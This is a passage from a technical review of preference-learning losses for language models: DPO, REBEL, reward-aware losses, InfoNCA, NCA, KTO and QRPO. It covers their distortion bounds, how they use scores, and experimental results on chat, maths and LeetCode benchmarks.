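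The proof then uses utilities that make this neglect as harmful as possible without changing the rankings. For prompts in the neglected group, almost all the utility comes from the top-ranked strategy, while for the other prompts, all 100 strategies have almost the same utility. The trained model's average utility is at most about 0.019 (0.1 × 0.1 from the neglected group and 0.9 × 0.01 from the rest). A model that always used the neglected strategy would average 0.109, nearly six times as much.

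This is a worst case in a strong sense, because the goal in the proof is chosen after the algorithm's behaviour is known. The theorem shows that every algorithm fails badly on some goal, but not how often that goal resembles one a developer has. The construction needs the choice of strategy to matter enormously for a small share of prompts and hardly at all for the rest. That could describe rare safety-critical questions, but it fits a set of maths problems less naturally.

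The number of prompts also matters. The full version of the bound is

$$\Omega\left(\min\left\{\sqrt{m},\ \frac{|Q|}{\sqrt{|Q|\,(\log|\Phi|+|Z|)}+|Z|}\right\}\right)$$

where |Q| is the number of possible prompts, |Z| the number of categories the model can use internally, and |Φ| the number of ways it could learn to assign prompts to categories. A model with 7 billion 16-bit parameters has at most about 2 to the power of 112 billion possible settings, so log|Φ| is at most about 8 × 10¹⁰. If |Z| is small and the unknown constants are ignored, the bound for 100 strategies reaches full strength at about 8 trillion prompts. The range of prompts that users might send is easily that large. A training set of 12,000 problems is not, and a large model could in principle memorise the best strategy for each one. The theorem is therefore about how well a model can do across the wider range of prompts,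 rather than on a small training set.

### What noisy labels can reveal

The main reply is that real comparisons are noisy, and under the Bradley-Terry model the noise reveals the size of the reward gap.

Wang and colleagues turn this into a general method. Their procedure compares a new response with one fixed response many times, converts the win rate into a reward difference, and passes that difference to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm as if it were a score. To use fewer labels, it collects comparisons only when the reward functions that still fit the data give different values for the new response. Wang and colleagues prove that the algorithm then needs no more interaction with its environment than it would with real rewards, and that the comparisons are the only extra data it needs.

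The number of comparisons needed rises steeply with the size of the gap, because the logistic curve flattens. A gap of 5 gives a win rate of 99.3%, and a gap of 6 gives 99.8%. By a rough calculation that allows two standard errors on either side, telling these apart takes about 3,900 comparisons, while telling a gap of 1 from no gap takes about 70. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the number of comparisons can grow exponentially with the range of rewards.

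The method also requires the developer to know the curve that links reward gaps to win rates. Wang and colleagues describe three outcomes in which the best beats the middle one 70% of the time, the middle one beats the worst 80% of the time, and the best beats the worst 90.3% of the time. On the logistic curve, the best outcome is 0.85 above the middle and the worst is 1.39 below it. A second curve fits the same percentages with gaps of 0.2 and 0.3. Now consider a gamble with a 61% chance of the best outcome and a 39% chance of the worst. It is slightly worse than the middle outcome on the first curve and slightly better on the second. (The published proof has these two chances the wrong way round, but the argument works once they are swapped.)

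Zhao and colleagues prove a second theorem for noisy labels. They assume that strategy i beats strategy j with probability uᵢ/(uᵢ + uⱼ), where u is utility. This is also a Bradley-Terry model, but with the logarithm of utility as the reward. Win rates then depend only on the ratio of the two utilities. Utilities of 0.9 and 0.1 on one prompt give a 90% win rate, and so do utilities of 0.009 and 0.001 on another, although the first prompt matters 100 times as much. For every algorithm there is again some goal on which it does badly, here with distortion at least of order m, ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound is larger than in the noiseless theorem because each prompt's utilities no longer have to add up to 1, so some prompts can matter far more than others.

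Whether human disagreement follows any such curve is an empirical question. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, point out that nearly everyone would prefer a response without a spelling mistake to the same response with one. Nearly everyone would also prefer accurate medical advice to dangerous advice, so the two win rates are about the same even though the medical choice matters much more. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of each pair, which is too few to estimate a win rate.

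A reward model can partly make up for this by pooling similar pairs, but the gaps it learns then depend on the assumed curve. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) proves that when the Bradley-Terry assumption is false, training finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the real preferences in Kullback–Leibler divergence. The gaps in that model may still be wrong.

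More reliable labels can make the worst case worse. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study a related problem in which the voters are people with different tastes. Each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with a sharpness η. The higher η is, the more consistently people choose the response they like better. In the worst case, RLHF and DPO have a distortion of at least about η, even without a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Nash learning, which trains on win rates between models instead of a reward, achieves the best possible guarantee of about η/2. As η grows, the labels approach the noiseless comparisons of a test suite, and all these bounds grow without limit.

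Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person instead of one are enough to work out the mix of preferences in a population. The second comparison helps when people disagree, but not when a test suite produces the comparisons.

### Right-or-wrong goals and a few scores

Much of the problem disappears if success is either right or wrong. Zhao and colleagues suggest telling annotators to record a tie unless one response is significantly better, which works when that coarse standard is good enough. The worst-case construction then fails, because prompts where the model's choice of strategy hardly matters produce ties instead of misleading votes.

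A short calculation shows how much a right-or-wrong verifier recovers. Suppose two strategies solve a problem with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and the developer repeatedly compares one answer from each. The first strategy's wins minus its losses, as a share of all comparisons, come to

$$p_1(1-p_2)-p_2(1-p_1)=p_1-p_2$$

This equals the difference in pass rates. Averaging it over all prompts shows which strategy has the higher average pass rate, even if the model cannot tell the prompts apart. The calculation works only if the developer counts ties instead of discarding them. This case is special because, as Halpern and colleagues explain, comparisons reliably identify the option with the highest average utility only when win rates depend linearly on utility differences.

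Goals with many degrees of success, such as the share of tests a program passes or the quality of a research report, do not have this property. For such goals, Zhao and colleagues recommend adding a small number of scores to the comparisons. They cite a result from voting theory that a method called Acceptable Range Voting keeps distortion below a fixed constant for any number of candidates m, using a number of scores proportional to log² m. Here the candidates are strategies, and log² m is about 21 for 100 strategies and 48 for 1,000.

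The saving may be smaller than it sounds. Zhao and colleagues do not say whether the count is per prompt or for the whole dataset. In the original voting problem it is per voter, which would mean per prompt here. With eight strategies, log² m is about 4, so a developer would need to score about half of them, even before any constant factor. The result also comes from ordinary elections with one winner, and Zhao and colleagues do not extend the proof to models that use different strategies for different prompts. A developer who already has a score for every response should keep the scores.

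### Do annotators mark down backtracking?

Zhao and colleagues argue that reasoning is especially vulnerable because useful reasoning habits are compromise candidates. Their main example is backtracking, where a model stops to check or redo a step. Backtracking wastes time on easy problems but helps solve some hard ones. They examined DeepSeek-R1's answers to ten problems and found that most of its backtracking was unnecessary. They take this as a sign that the model cannot tell when it needs to backtrack and has learned to do it often.

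They then tested whether an annotator would prefer answers without backtracking. They took 50 questions from each of two benchmarks, MATH and LiveBench, and generated ten answers per question with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. From the correct answers to a question, they chose one with backtracking and one without. A stronger model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, acted as the annotator and picked the better answer. It received either detailed instructions closely based on those given to human labellers in earlier RLHF work, or a short request to choose the better solution.

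The main test compared the longest correct answer that used backtracking with the shortest correct answer that didn't. A second test used the shortest answer of each kind, to reduce the effect of length. The table shows how often the annotator chose each kind.

| Answers compared | Instructions | LiveBench: backtracking / direct | MATH: backtracking / direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest backtracking, shortest direct | Detailed | 41% / 52% | 22% / 78% |
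| Longest backtracking, shortest direct | Short | 30% / 70% | 6% / 94% |
| Shortest of each | Detailed | 44% / 56% | 28% / 72% |
| Shortest of each | Short | 30% / 70% | 22% / 78% |

The annotator preferred direct answers in every row, but the LiveBench result with detailed instructions is close to even. The samples were probably also small. Not every question has a correct answer of each kind, and Zhao and colleagues do not report how many pairs remained. All the percentages are consistent with 27 pairs for LiveBench and 18 for MATH. If those are the real numbers, the difference between 41% and 52% is three pairs.

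A simulated annotator can show what labels a developer would get from this model with these instructions, which is useful because many developers use language models as judges. It cannot show what people would choose. The detailed instructions warned against "overly long or rambling answers", so some of the preference may reflect the instructions. Zhao and colleagues did not train a model on the labels, so the study does not show that such labels reduce backtracking or accuracy.

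The study is also limited because it compares only correct answers, while backtracking is meant to turn wrong answers into right ones. Whether direct answers would win overall depends on how often backtracking does this. Suppose backtracking solves 80% of problems and direct answering solves 60%, independently of each other. In 32% of pairs only the backtracking answer is right, in 12% only the direct answer is right, in 48% both are right, and in 8% both are wrong. If the annotator always chooses a right answer over a wrong one, prefers the direct answer in 78% of the pairs where both are right, and splits the pairs where both are wrong evenly, direct answering wins 53% of comparisons despite being much less accurate.

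So the mechanism is plausible when annotators compare two correct answers. A developer who uses a verifier to pair right answers with wrong ones avoids it, because pairs of correct answers never enter the data. With those pairs, backtracking in the same example would be on the chosen side in 32% of cases and on the rejected side in 12%.

The study also does not show whether the comparison format is responsible. An annotator that dislikes backtracking might also give it low scores. Zhao and colleagues' argument holds only if the dislike is slight, so that a comparison exaggerates it and a score would not. The study could have tested this by having the same annotator score each answer.

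### Putting a price on each improvement

Whitfill and Slocum reach a similar conclusion from a simpler argument that does not depend on strategies or categories. Suppose training can produce only two models. The first gives the better response to one prompt, and the second to another. Two developers agree about which response is better on each prompt, but one cares more about the first prompt and the other about the second, so they want different models. Their comparison data are identical, so any algorithm that uses only those data must choose the same model for both, and one developer gets the wrong model.

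In one illustration, a model avoids a serious medical error on one prompt, while its rival is slightly better on two others. If avoiding the error is worth 100 and each of the rival's advantages is worth 0.2, the first model is clearly better overall but loses two of the three comparisons.

This proof does not show how much is lost, and it applies only to comparisons between responses to the same prompt. A developer could instead ask which of two improvements on different prompts matters more, or give important prompts more weight by hand. The problem also arises only if the model can't improve on all prompts at once. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples during a DPO run and found that 27% ended with a higher loss than they started with, even though the average loss fell. Trade-offs between prompts could explain this, but so could ordinary overfitting.

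Five labellers were asked how much they would pay to replace the worse of two chatbot responses with the better one, as a measure of the size of the improvement. They did not actually pay, and some instead valued improvements relative to a reference improvement. The resulting dataset contains more than 25,000 judgments. The labellers reported that each judgment took roughly 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. Agreement was about 67% on a small set that more than one person labelled, so the labels were far from precise.

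A less demanding option is to let annotators say whether a response is slightly or much better than another. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) introduces a way to train reward models on these labels and reports that it matches or outperforms earlier methods on chat, reasoning and safety tasks. But the labels still do not show whether one large improvement is worth two small ones or twenty.

Whitfill and Slocum used the amounts in cardinal DPO, which trains the margin of each pair to match the stated value. Their first experiment compared it with ordinary DPO, using two hypothetical models that differed on only three prompts. Each method adjusted a single number that set the mix between the two models. Labellers judged the responses to each prompt and also said which model they preferred overall. Cardinal DPO favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, and DPO in 83.3%.

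The two methods disagreed in 48 cases. Cardinal DPO made an acceptable choice in 44 of these and DPO in 16, which implies that the labellers were indifferent in 12. In the other 36, they preferred Cardinal DPO's choice 32 times and DPO's 4 times. This is good evidence that the amounts carry information that comparisons lack. But the high success rate of plain DPO shows that counting wins usually gave the right answer here. The same labellers supplied the amounts and the overall preferences, so some may have reached their preferences by adding up their own figures.

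In a second experiment, a reward model scored pairs of responses in place of human judges. Whitfill and Slocum trained one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with cardinal DPO, which used the score gaps, and another with DPO, which used only the winners. Cardinal DPO improved the average score about 50% more than DPO did. It also improved the score more in 2,000 training steps than DPO did in 14,000. The scores are exact, so label noise cannot explain the difference. However, the loss function changed along with the labels, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

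The gains were smaller with the human data. The table shows how often each model's implicit rewards ranked held-out pairs correctly, and then its results on the Arena-Hard chatbot benchmark.

| Measure | DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Pairs weighted by stated value | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
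| Arena-Hard win rate against GPT-4 | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Consistent with the theory, cardinal DPO was hardly better overall, but it did better on the pairs that labellers valued most and worse on matters of style. The Arena-Hard improvement is 55% in relative terms but only 2.1 percentage points, reported without error bars, and both models lost nearly all their comparisons. Cardinal DPO's advantage on held-out pairs also depended on β. At β = 0.01, it ranked 65% of all pairs correctly and DPO 50%, but at β = 0.25 both ranked only 34% correctly.

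On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, DPO scored 56.7% and cardinal DPO scored 56.4%. Whitfill and Slocum did not train on long chains of thought or use a verifier, so how much a reasoning model would benefit is still unknown.

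## Choosing a loss that uses the scores

A developer who already has scores can use them without giving up DPO's simplicity. For the ideal model, the margin between two responses equals the difference in their rewards. DPO replaces that difference with a label showing which response is preferred. Several later losses keep the difference, and others train on individual responses, each with its own target.

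### Matching the margin to the score gap

In 2024 NVIDIA trained its Nemotron-4 340B model with a loss that keeps the score gap. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, extended it into a family of losses. The original needs two responses to a prompt and a score for each. It multiplies the gap between the scores, Δr, by a scale η and turns the result into a probability p. It does the same with the margin m, and the loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two:

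$$\mathcal{L}=p\log\frac{p}{\sigma(m)}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-\sigma(m)},\qquad p=\sigma(\eta\,\Delta r)$$

The gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\big(p-\sigma(m)\big)(g_c-g_r)$$

If the gap is infinite, p is 1, so the second term of the loss vanishes and the first becomes −log σ(m), which is the DPO loss. DPO is therefore the special case in which every chosen response scores infinitely higher than the rejected one.

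A finite score gap affects both the weight of the first update and the margin at which the weight reaches zero. With a scale η of 5, a gap of 0.1 gives p = 0.62 and a starting weight of 0.12, while a gap of 0.9 gives p = 0.989 and a starting weight of 0.49. DPO starts both pairs at 0.5. The weight reaches zero when the margin equals η times the gap, which is 0.5 for the first pair and 4.5 for the second. If updates on other prompts raise the margin above that value, the weight becomes negative and further updates on the pair lower the margin.

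REBEL, which Gao and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs the same data and uses the squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{REBEL}}=(m-\Delta r)^2$$

This loss has no separate scale parameter, because multiplying the scores by 5 has the same effect on the ideal model as dividing β by 5. Gao and colleagues designed it to run in rounds with fresh responses, but it also works on a fixed dataset. Cardinal DPO also trains the margin towards a stated value.

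DPO with an offset, from Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), makes a smaller change. It subtracts an offset δ, which grows with the score gap, from the margin:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{offset}}=-\log\sigma(m-\delta)$$

With the offset, the model needs a larger margin on pairs with a larger score gap to reach the same loss. The loss still falls as the margin grows, so the offset does not give DPO a stopping point.

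| Loss | Starting weight, gap 0.1 | Starting weight, gap 0.9 | Margin where the push ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.5 | 0.5 | none |
| Reward-aware, scale 5 | 0.12 | 0.49 | 0.5 and 4.5 |
| REBEL, scores multiplied by 5 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 0.5 and 4.5 |
| Offset of 5 times the gap | 0.62 | 0.99 | none |
| Offset equal to the log of the gap | 0.09 | 0.47 | none |

Only the ratio within each row matters, since the learning rate can compensate for the overall size. REBEL's weights are proportional to the gap. The reward-aware weights level off at 0.5, so a few pairs with very large gaps cannot dominate an update.

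The scale needs to be chosen carefully. Sun and colleagues tried values from 1 to 100. At 100, even a gap of 0.1 has a starting weight of 0.49995, so training begins almost exactly as it would with DPO.

The scale also determines whether the reward-aware loss avoids the voting problem described earlier, where strategy A (scores of 1, 1 and 0) won more comparisons than C (0.9, 0.9 and 0.8) although C was better overall. Comparing A with C on these three prompts, the loss fits the average of the three values of p. At a scale of 5 the average is 0.42, which favours C. At 100 it is 0.67, which favours A, as DPO does. REBEL fits the average score gap of −0.2 and favours C at any scale.

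These losses recover the gap between two responses' scores but not the scores themselves. Training still raises the probability of program G, which passes 2 of 20 tests, when the developer pairs it with H, which passes none. REBEL avoids this problem if it trains on every pair. At the first update, the net push on a program is then the sum of its score gaps to the other seven. This sum is eight times GRPO's plain advantage, which is the program's score minus the group average. Sun and colleagues prove that, with fresh responses, their squared loss on a whole group is the same as REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, a reinforcement learning method close to GRPO.

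If a verifier returns only 1 or 0, every usable pair has a score gap of 1, so a loss that uses the gap cannot treat one pair differently from another. REBEL has the same fixed target for all pairs, like IPO, the loss that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed. The reward-aware loss becomes DPO with smoothed labels, which treats each label as correct with probability σ(η). The only remaining benefit is the finite target, which keeps the penalty for moving away from the reference model effective.

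### Learning from a whole group

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, start from K scored responses to one prompt. Their first loss, InfoNCA, turns the scores r into shares w that add up to one, and trains the implicit rewards ρ to produce the same shares:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{InfoNCA}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{K}w_i\log\frac{e^{\rho_i}}{\sum_j e^{\rho_j}},\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{r_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\alpha}}$$

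The temperature α is the reciprocal of NVIDIA's scale. With two responses, the loss at α = 0.2 differs from the reward-aware loss at scale 5 only by a constant. As α approaches zero, the two-response loss becomes the DPO loss.

At the first update, the push on a response is its share minus 1/K. For the eight programs, with α at 0.2, the loss pushes A, B and C up with weights of 0.24, 0.16 and 0.10, and pushes the other five down with weights between 0.08 and 0.12. Program B, which passes 19 tests, now goes up even though A beats it.

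The other loss, NCA, gives each response an absolute target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NCA}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[w_i\log\sigma(\rho_i)+\frac{1}{K}\log\sigma(-\rho_i)\Big]$$

The first term raises the implicit reward and the second lowers it. They balance at ρ = log(K·w), which is 1.08 for A, 0.83 for B and −3.9 for H. The best response always has a share of at least 1/K, so its target is never below zero. This helps prevent the probability of good responses from falling, as it can under DPO.

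Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 had scored four responses to each of about 64,000 prompts. They compared their losses with DPO on one pair per prompt and DPO on several pairs per prompt. MT-bench and AlpacaEval are chat tests graded by GPT-4. The last column shows how often human judges preferred a model to the one trained with DPO on one pair per prompt.

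| Training | MT-bench | AlpacaEval | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best against one random response | 7.34 | 90.6% | 50% |
| DPO, best against each of the other three | 7.22 | 91.6% | 58.1% |
| DPO, all six pairs | 7.38 | 90.3% | 48.1% |
| InfoNCA, four responses | 7.63 | 92.4% | 56.9% |
| NCA, four responses | 7.52 | 90.3% | 59.4% |

The scores may have contributed little to InfoNCA's lead. When Chen and colleagues gave InfoNCA two responses per prompt, it reached 7.38 on MT-bench and 90.7% on AlpacaEval, almost the same as DPO. With two responses, InfoNCA differs from DPO mainly in using the score gap. Most of the improvement appeared only when the loss could use more responses.

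NCA made a much larger difference on UltraInteract, a set of preference pairs for reasoning tasks. The 7-billion-parameter model's average over eight reasoning, maths and coding tests was 24.5% before this training, 25.5% after DPO and 35.7% after NCA. A larger Mixtral model averaged 56.3% before training, 50.1% after DPO and 57.9% after NCA. Neither method received reward scores here, so the gains come from NCA's absolute targets.

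### Good and bad labels without pairs

KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs only a good or bad label for each response. It takes its name from the two psychologists behind prospect theory, a model of how people value gains and losses. With ρ as the implicit reward, the loss for one response is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}}=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\big(1-\sigma(\rho-z)\big)&\text{if the response is good}\\ \lambda_U\,\big(1-\sigma(z-\rho)\big)&\text{if it is bad}\end{cases}$$

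Here z is β times an estimate of how far the trained model has moved from the reference model. It serves as a shared zero point in place of the second response. The two λ weights let a developer compensate for having many more bad responses than good ones.

One advantage of KTO with a right-or-wrong verifier is that it can use a prompt even when all eight answers are wrong. But it cannot use finer scores. A developer with a test suite has to choose a threshold, such as 18 tests out of 20, and KTO then treats a program that passes 17 the same as one that passes none.

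### Giving each response a target

Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO), the method that Matrenok and colleagues propose, uses a number for each response and needs no pair. It returns to the equation from which DPO began, in which the implicit reward of a response under the ideal model is r(x,y) − β log Z(x). If Z(x) were known, one scored response would be enough to determine how far its probability should move. Grouping responses by their scores shows that Z(x) depends only on how the reference model's scores are distributed:

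$$Z(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

That distribution differs from prompt to prompt, so QRPO replaces the score with one whose distribution is known in advance. The reference model writes several responses to the prompt and the developer scores them. The quantile q of a training response is the share of these reference responses that score no higher than it does. If ties are rare, the quantiles of the reference model's own responses spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the original scores looked like. Z is then a simple integral with the same value for every prompt:

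$$Z_q=\int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\,dt=\beta\,\big(e^{1/\beta}-1\big)$$

Training is an ordinary regression on single responses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{QRPO}}=\left(q-\beta\log Z_q-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^2$$

With β at 0.1, Z_q is about 2,200 and β log Z_q is 0.77. A response at quantile 0.9 has a target log-ratio of (0.9 − 0.77)/0.1 = 1.3, so its probability should rise to about 3.7 times its value under the reference model. At quantile 0.5 the target log-ratio is −2.7, so the probability should fall to about 0.07 times the reference value. Only responses above quantile 0.77 should become more likely, and the best should become ten times as likely. Matrenok and colleagues show that the ideal model behaves roughly like a procedure that draws 1/β + 1 responses from the reference model, here 11, and keeps the best.

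Generating the reference samples takes extra compute, although the developer can train on them too. They also make the target noisy. With 20 samples, the standard error of a quantile near 0.9 is about 0.07, enough to halve or double the target of 3.7.

Quantiles also discard the spacing between scores. Ranked against one another, the eight programs have quantiles of 1, 0.875, 0.75 and so on down to 0.125. The steps are equal, as with DPO's pushes, so the target falls by a factor of 3.5 both from A to B and from C to D. Matrenok and colleagues let a developer transform the quantiles, for instance into a bell curve, but the same transformation applies to every prompt, so it cannot recover the gaps between scores specific to each prompt.

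A quantile is a win rate against random reference responses, which is the quantity Borda counting adds up. If a model cannot distinguish the three prompts in the voting example, QRPO favours A over C, as DPO does. QRPO therefore uses information that DPO does not, namely how a response ranks against the model's usual output, but it still does not use the size of the gaps between scores.

### Scores with few distinct values

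The calculation of Z_q fails when scores are tied. If 20 programs all fail every test, each scores no lower than the others, so each has a quantile of 1, and the formula would make all 20 more likely.

For scores with fewer than about ten possible values, Matrenok and colleagues derive another version. The developer counts how often each value occurs among the reference samples and computes Z as a weighted sum. If all 20 programs have the same score, their target becomes the reference probability and nothing changes. For a right-or-wrong verifier and a pass rate p, right answers have quantile 1 and wrong ones 1 − p, which gives

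$$Z(x)=p\,e^{1/\beta}+(1-p)\,e^{(1-p)/\beta}$$

The difference between the scores of a right and a wrong answer is now only the pass rate p, so the targets for hard problems are weak. With β at 0.1, the ideal model would raise a pass rate of 50% to 99%, but a pass rate of 12.5% only to 33%. Keeping the original scores of 1 and 0 avoids this, and the developer can still find Z by counting. Matrenok and colleagues did not test the version for scores with few possible values, so how well it works in practice is unknown.

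### QRPO on programming problems

The most relevant experiment for a developer with a test suite used LeetCode problems, which are short programming exercises. Matrenok and colleagues took an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning and first fine-tuned it further on correct solutions to 2,641 problems. The model then wrote 20 programs per problem, and each program's score was the share of tests it passed. They kept partial scores partly because some tests check cases that the problem does not specify. Under pass/fail scoring, a program that failed one such test would count as a failure even if its score was 0.99.

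DPO, REBEL and SimPO (a relative of DPO that divides log-probabilities by response length) received the 20 programs as ten random pairs. QRPO received them one by one and also used them as its reference samples. The researchers tried nine combinations of learning rate and β for each method, chose the best run on half of 228 held-out problems, and reported the average share of tests passed on the other half.

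| Training | Half used to choose the run | Half used for the result |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.6% | 20.9% |
| Fine-tuning on correct solutions only | 21.5% | 18.8% |
| SimPO | 28.0% | 22.3% |
| REBEL | 30.1% | 26.1% |
| DPO | 31.7% | 30.2% |
| QRPO | 31.6% | 32.7% |

QRPO's lead over DPO is small. There is no lead on the half used to choose the run, and on the other half the lead amounts to fewer than three problems' worth of tests. The published error margins cover variation from repeatedly sampling one trained model, but not variation between training runs.

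The result also provides little evidence about fine-grained scores. The best QRPO run used a β of 0.01, at which only responses above quantile 0.954 should become more likely. The second-best of 20 programs has a quantile of 0.95, so the loss made the top program in each set, and any tied with it, more likely and the rest less likely.

Matrenok and colleagues trained 225 chat models with each method. With Llama, QRPO had the highest length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, at 50.6% on one dataset and 49.8% on another, compared with 47.7% and 39.4% for DPO. With Mistral, QRPO scored 44.4% and DPO 42.1% on one dataset, and both scored 38.8% on the other. For the dataset behind the 50.6% result, they used a single reference response per prompt, which made each quantile either 0 or 1, so a detailed score cannot explain QRPO's advantage on that dataset.

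Using the scores did seem to reduce length bias. The reward model had been trained not to favour long answers. For the best Llama models, implicit rewards rose with length after DPO and SimPO but not after REBEL and QRPO. Converting the scores into preference labels may have reintroduced the bias.

The Swiss AI Initiative, which supported the research on QRPO, also used it after supervised fine-tuning to align Apertus, a pair of open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters released in September 2025. Both are general assistants, so this is not evidence of how well QRPO works with long chains of thought.

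### Why REBEL trails DPO

REBEL uses the size of every score gap, yet it did worse than DPO on LeetCode and no better on chat. Sun and colleagues ran experiments that help to explain this. They treated the scores from a large NVIDIA reward model as ground truth, so they contained no error. Llama 3 models answered 120,000 chat prompts, and each training pair combined the highest-scoring response with a random one. The same reward model was then used to compare the trained models' answers with those of the starting model.

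| Loss, fixed dataset | Responses per prompt | Win rate, 8B | Win rate, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2 | 70.5% | 81.7% |
| SimPO | 2 | 71.6% | 79.6% |
| KTO | 2 | 65.8% | 68.9% |
| Reward-aware | 2 | 69.1% | 78.7% |
| Reward-aware | 4 | 70.2% | 77.1% |
| Squared error | 2 | 63.3% | 72.1% |
| Squared error | 4 | 60.1% | 76.1% |

With two responses, the squared error is REBEL's loss. REBEL trails DPO by seven to ten percentage points, while the reward-aware loss, trained on the same score gaps, comes close to DPO. This suggests that REBEL's problem is the squared error, not its use of scores. A pair with a gap of 0.9 starts with nine times the weight of a pair with a gap of 0.1, so a few extreme pairs can dominate an update. On LeetCode, many random pairs probably contained two poor programs with similar scores, and REBEL would have learned little from them. QRPO also uses a squared error,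 but its quantiles are spread more evenly than raw scores.

Tuning is the other likely cause. On LeetCode, Matrenok and colleagues tried β values of 0.0001, 0.01 and 1 for REBEL, but 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 for DPO. REBEL's values were a hundredfold apart, so the search could easily have missed its best setting. In NVIDIA's experiments, the ratio of β to the scale determines the ideal model. This ratio ranged from 0.00001 to 0.01 for the reward-aware loss but from 0.003 to 0.1 for the squared error, so the squared error was never tested at settings that let the model move as far from the reference model. Training with the reward-aware loss on the LeetCode pairs, with equally fine tuning for every method, would help to separate these explanations.

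The table also shows that using the score gaps did not beat DPO for chat with exact scores and a fixed dataset. Sun and colleagues conclude that DPO, SimPO and the reward-aware loss perform similarly when well tuned. Best-versus-random pairs may hide some of the benefit, because few of them are nearly equal when the best response stands out. KTO did worst at 70 billion parameters, but every prompt came with a good and a bad response, so KTO could not benefit from unpaired data.

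### Using scores only to choose the pairs

A developer can also use the scores to build better pairs and leave the loss unchanged. In *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026) use the scores to choose the pairs, and the loss they give is ordinary DPO, although they present their method as a replacement for binary labels.

A model wrote eight solutions to each of 450 maths problems, using a prompt for a different strategy each time, such as working backwards or checking each step. A language model scored every solution between 0 and 1 for correctness, efficiency and coherence. The first round of training paired the best strategy with each of the others. The second round paired solutions that used the same strategy, mostly an original and a corrected version, and deliberately included some pairs with small score gaps.

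| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 8B model | Before training | DPO on binary labels | Continuous-utility DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMath | 64.2% | 65.3% | 69.8% |
| HARDMath2 | 42.1% | 43.2% | 48.7% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 74.3% | 76.1% | 79.2% |

The gains over binary DPO are consistent, but the new method changes several things at once. It adds corrected solutions and a second round of training, and it chooses pairs differently. In a separate test of how well the models ranked held-out pairs, binary DPO led slightly, 46.8% to 45.6%, when both methods had a quarter of the second-round data. With all the data, continuous-utility DPO led 58.9% to 56.4%.

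Mohsin and colleagues also prove that differences in implicit reward end up equal to differences in score, assuming the lower-scoring response wins as often as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. In their training pairs the higher-scoring solution is always chosen, so the proof does not apply and the loss has no finite target for the difference in implicit reward. They find that implicit rewards still rise almost linearly with the scores after training. That can happen when training stops early, but a developer who wants the difference in implicit reward to match the difference in score needs a loss with that target.

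## Computing the loss on very long responses

The implicit reward of a response is a sum over its tokens, so the margin can become very large when responses are long. Suppose both responses in a pair have the same length, and training has made the chosen response's tokens 0.5% more likely on average and the rejected response's tokens 0.5% less likely. The log-ratios then differ by about 0.01 per token. With beta at 0.1, the margin is about 0.001 times the length in tokens.

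| Tokens in each response | Margin | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.27 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 0.0067 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.00005 |

The gradient for the longest pair adds terms from 50 times as many tokens as the gradient for the shortest, but it is still about 200 times smaller. The model learns almost nothing more from the longest pair, even though the probability of each token has changed by only half a percent.

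Under the original objective, training should have stopped even earlier. With a right-or-wrong verifier, the ideal margin is 1, which at 10,000 tokens is a difference of only 0.001 per token. The penalty for moving away from the reference model applies to the whole response, so the same beta allows a much smaller change per token in long responses.

The model will probably never write either of these exact responses again, so training is useful only if it changes other responses. An even shift of half a percent per token may hardly change them. A shift of 5 on each of 20 decisive tokens would produce the same margin but could change them a great deal.

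### How soon the weight collapses

*Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) reports this effect on responses of about 500 tokens. The training used negative preference optimisation, which keeps only the rejected half of DPO's loss, with beta at 0.1. The loss started at 13.86 and was below 0.0005 at every recorded step from step 50 on, which implies a gradient weight below 0.00003. That part of the loss therefore had almost no effect on the remaining 450 steps of training.

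The same experiments suggest that the collapse can also protect the model. They used a per-token average instead of the sum of log-ratios and tested several values of beta. For 500-token responses, the usual setting corresponds to a beta of about 50 on this scale. The table shows how DPO affected the reasoning model QwQ's performance on GSM8K (school maths problems) and MMLU (general knowledge).

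| Beta on the per-token scale | GSM8K, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| About 50 (ordinary DPO) | 88.3% / 83.7% | 83.0% / 82.3% |
| 16 | 93.7% / 61.0% | 86.7% / 12.7% |
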